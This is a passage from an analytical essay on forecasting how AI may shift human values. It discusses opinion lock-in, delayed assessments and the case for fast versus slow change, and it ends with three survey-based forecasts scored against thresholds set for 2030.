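- **New versions:** On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes they could study.
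- **Heaviest users:** Among the most active 1%, new versions went with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A more basic objection is that they measured which subjects people mentioned, not people's opinions on those subjects. If a thousand users all wrote about abortion, the measure would show little variety even if they disagreed completely.

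Another reason for doubt is that companies decide how a model should respond to moral questions, rather than simply training it on whatever users say, and can change this in the next version. A company could therefore break the feedback loop between users and models, or replace the public's values with its own. Similar worries about social media are unresolved. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendations trapped people in echo chambers, but also studies that found the opposite.

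If lock-in is strong, opinion will move less than it did in the past, and a forecast of no change will be hard to beat. If AI instead mainly persuades people by exposing them to better arguments, forecasts based on past rates of change will underestimate how far opinion moves. Researchers could find out which is happening by surveying the same people every year. They would compare heavy users of AI with similar people who rarely use it, looking at how fast each group's opinions change and whether they become more alike.

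### Assessments that arrive late

Pauketat and colleagues collected their 2024 data in November and December of that year and published the comparison in February 2026. In their usual sample, only 29% of people said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% had none of the experiences the survey listed. A fourteen-month delay is short for social research, but AI changes so quickly that the people surveyed had seen much less of it than readers had by the time the results came out.

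The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys specialists and successful forecasters about AI, reported in 2026 that the typical expert on its panel seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress. An assessment based on such forecasts will tend to leave out uses of AI that arrive before the assessment is finished.

The speed of AI development affects some methods more than others. A report in anticipatory technology ethics may describe outdated systems by the time it is finished, while ethical technology assessment can keep up better because its discussions are ongoing. Impact statements for conferences are quick to write, but they come too late to change the research.

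Techno-ethical scenarios have a different problem, because AI may cause new disputes before people have settled the last one. A school may still be debating whether pupils can use a chatbot to improve an essay when chatbots become able to do the reading, write the essay and take the online quiz. A realistic scenario would need to include several unresolved controversies at once, which would create far more possible endings.

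Uncertainty about how fast AI will advance affects forecasts of values less than forecasts of devices, because values usually change more slowly. A forecaster can also make the forecast conditional, which avoids having to predict when the technology will be good enough. One such forecast is "If AI tutors teach most American children by 2030, at least half of parents will think it acceptable for a child to have no human teacher in some subjects."

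### The case for large changes

The best argument for expecting AI to change values greatly is that it affects several things morality depends on at once. The industrial revolution changed how people worked, and the pill changed the consequences of sex. AI could change work, friendship, how people form opinions and which beings might deserve moral concern. If Morris is roughly right that values follow the way people make a living, a society that no longer needs most human labour would soon stop admiring hard work. It might move toward Danaher's artificial corner, where people value leisure and abundance.

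AI systems could also become the first candidates for moral concern that can speak for themselves to everyone at once. Animals have always depended on human advocates. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 88% that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would be insisting that they had good or bad experiences, and a median of 70% for demands for civil rights. If such systems were also more persuasive than champion debaters, moral views about them could change much faster than views about animals have.

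A few companies can change within days how their AI assistants discuss moral questions with a great many people. Earlier changes in values spread through families, churches, schools and broadcasters, which rarely all changed together.

### The case for slow adaptation

Human values could change gradually even if AI keeps improving. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AI is best understood as a "normal technology". They think its effects depend on how fast people and institutions adopt it and reorganise around it, which can take decades even if the inventions come quickly. Changes in values would normally come later still, after people have lived with the results.

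History suggests that values change more slowly than forecasters expect. Toffler predicted that the ideal of lifelong marriage would fade, and Kahn and Wiener predicted the same of the wish to work, but both have largely persisted. Generational replacement, one of the ways values change, is also slow.

Rethink Priorities polled about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 and found that worry about AI had been rising since 2023 but was still low for most people. Belief that AI could be sentient had not changed, which is more striking because the public had just seen machines learn to hold a conversation. People may be able to use a fluent machine every day and still regard it as a kind of appliance.

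Someone who expects large changes can fairly object that most people in those surveys had barely used AI, so the results may not predict what people will value after living with it for a long time. For the period up to 2030, though, continuity seems the better starting point for old and general values, such as whether work matters or whether cruelty is wrong. It is a worse guide to norms about AI itself. Nobody grew up with a rule about whether to tell a friend that a chatbot wrote your condolence letter, so there is no old habit to slow the change.

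### Three forecasts that could be scored by 2030

The forecasts below illustrate the format. Their probabilities are rough judgements, not the output of a model. The first two forecasts use AIMS questions, and the third uses the General Social Survey's question about whether people would go on working if they didn't need the money.

| Survey item | Earlier results | Threshold, by the end of 2030 | Probability |
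|---|---|---|---|
| "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2023 | At least 50% agree | 15% |
| "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" | 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 | At least 70% agree | 60% |
| Would continue to work if rich enough not to | About 70% in 1973 and in the late 1990s | Below 60% | 10% |

The first forecast is about who counts morally. Support for legal rights for AI hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, so it would have to break clearly with that trend to reach half. The probability isn't lower because persuasive machines that claim to suffer could cause such a break.

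Support for the ban would reach 82% in 2030 if it followed a straight line through the 2021 and 2024 results, and would stay at 66% if nothing changed. The threshold lies between these two forecasts. Some people may want a ban because they fear sentient machines, and others because they want to spare the machines from suffering. This item can't separate those motives, so anyone who scores it should also look at the answers about moral concern.

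To keep the scoring fair, the scorer should use AIMS results from the usual panels, not from Prolific, and leave out people with no opinion, as before. The results should come from the last wave collected in 2029 or 2030. The institute says it intends to repeat the survey periodically, but if it doesn't run one in those years, the first two forecasts are void.

The third forecast tests whether people are starting to care less about work, as Danaher's model implies for a society that relies on AI. The scorer should use the last survey with interviews completed by the end of 2030, and compare people who answered in person with people who answered online. A fall below 60% wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, but a much larger fall in occupations where AI had taken over most tasks would be a good reason to suspect it.
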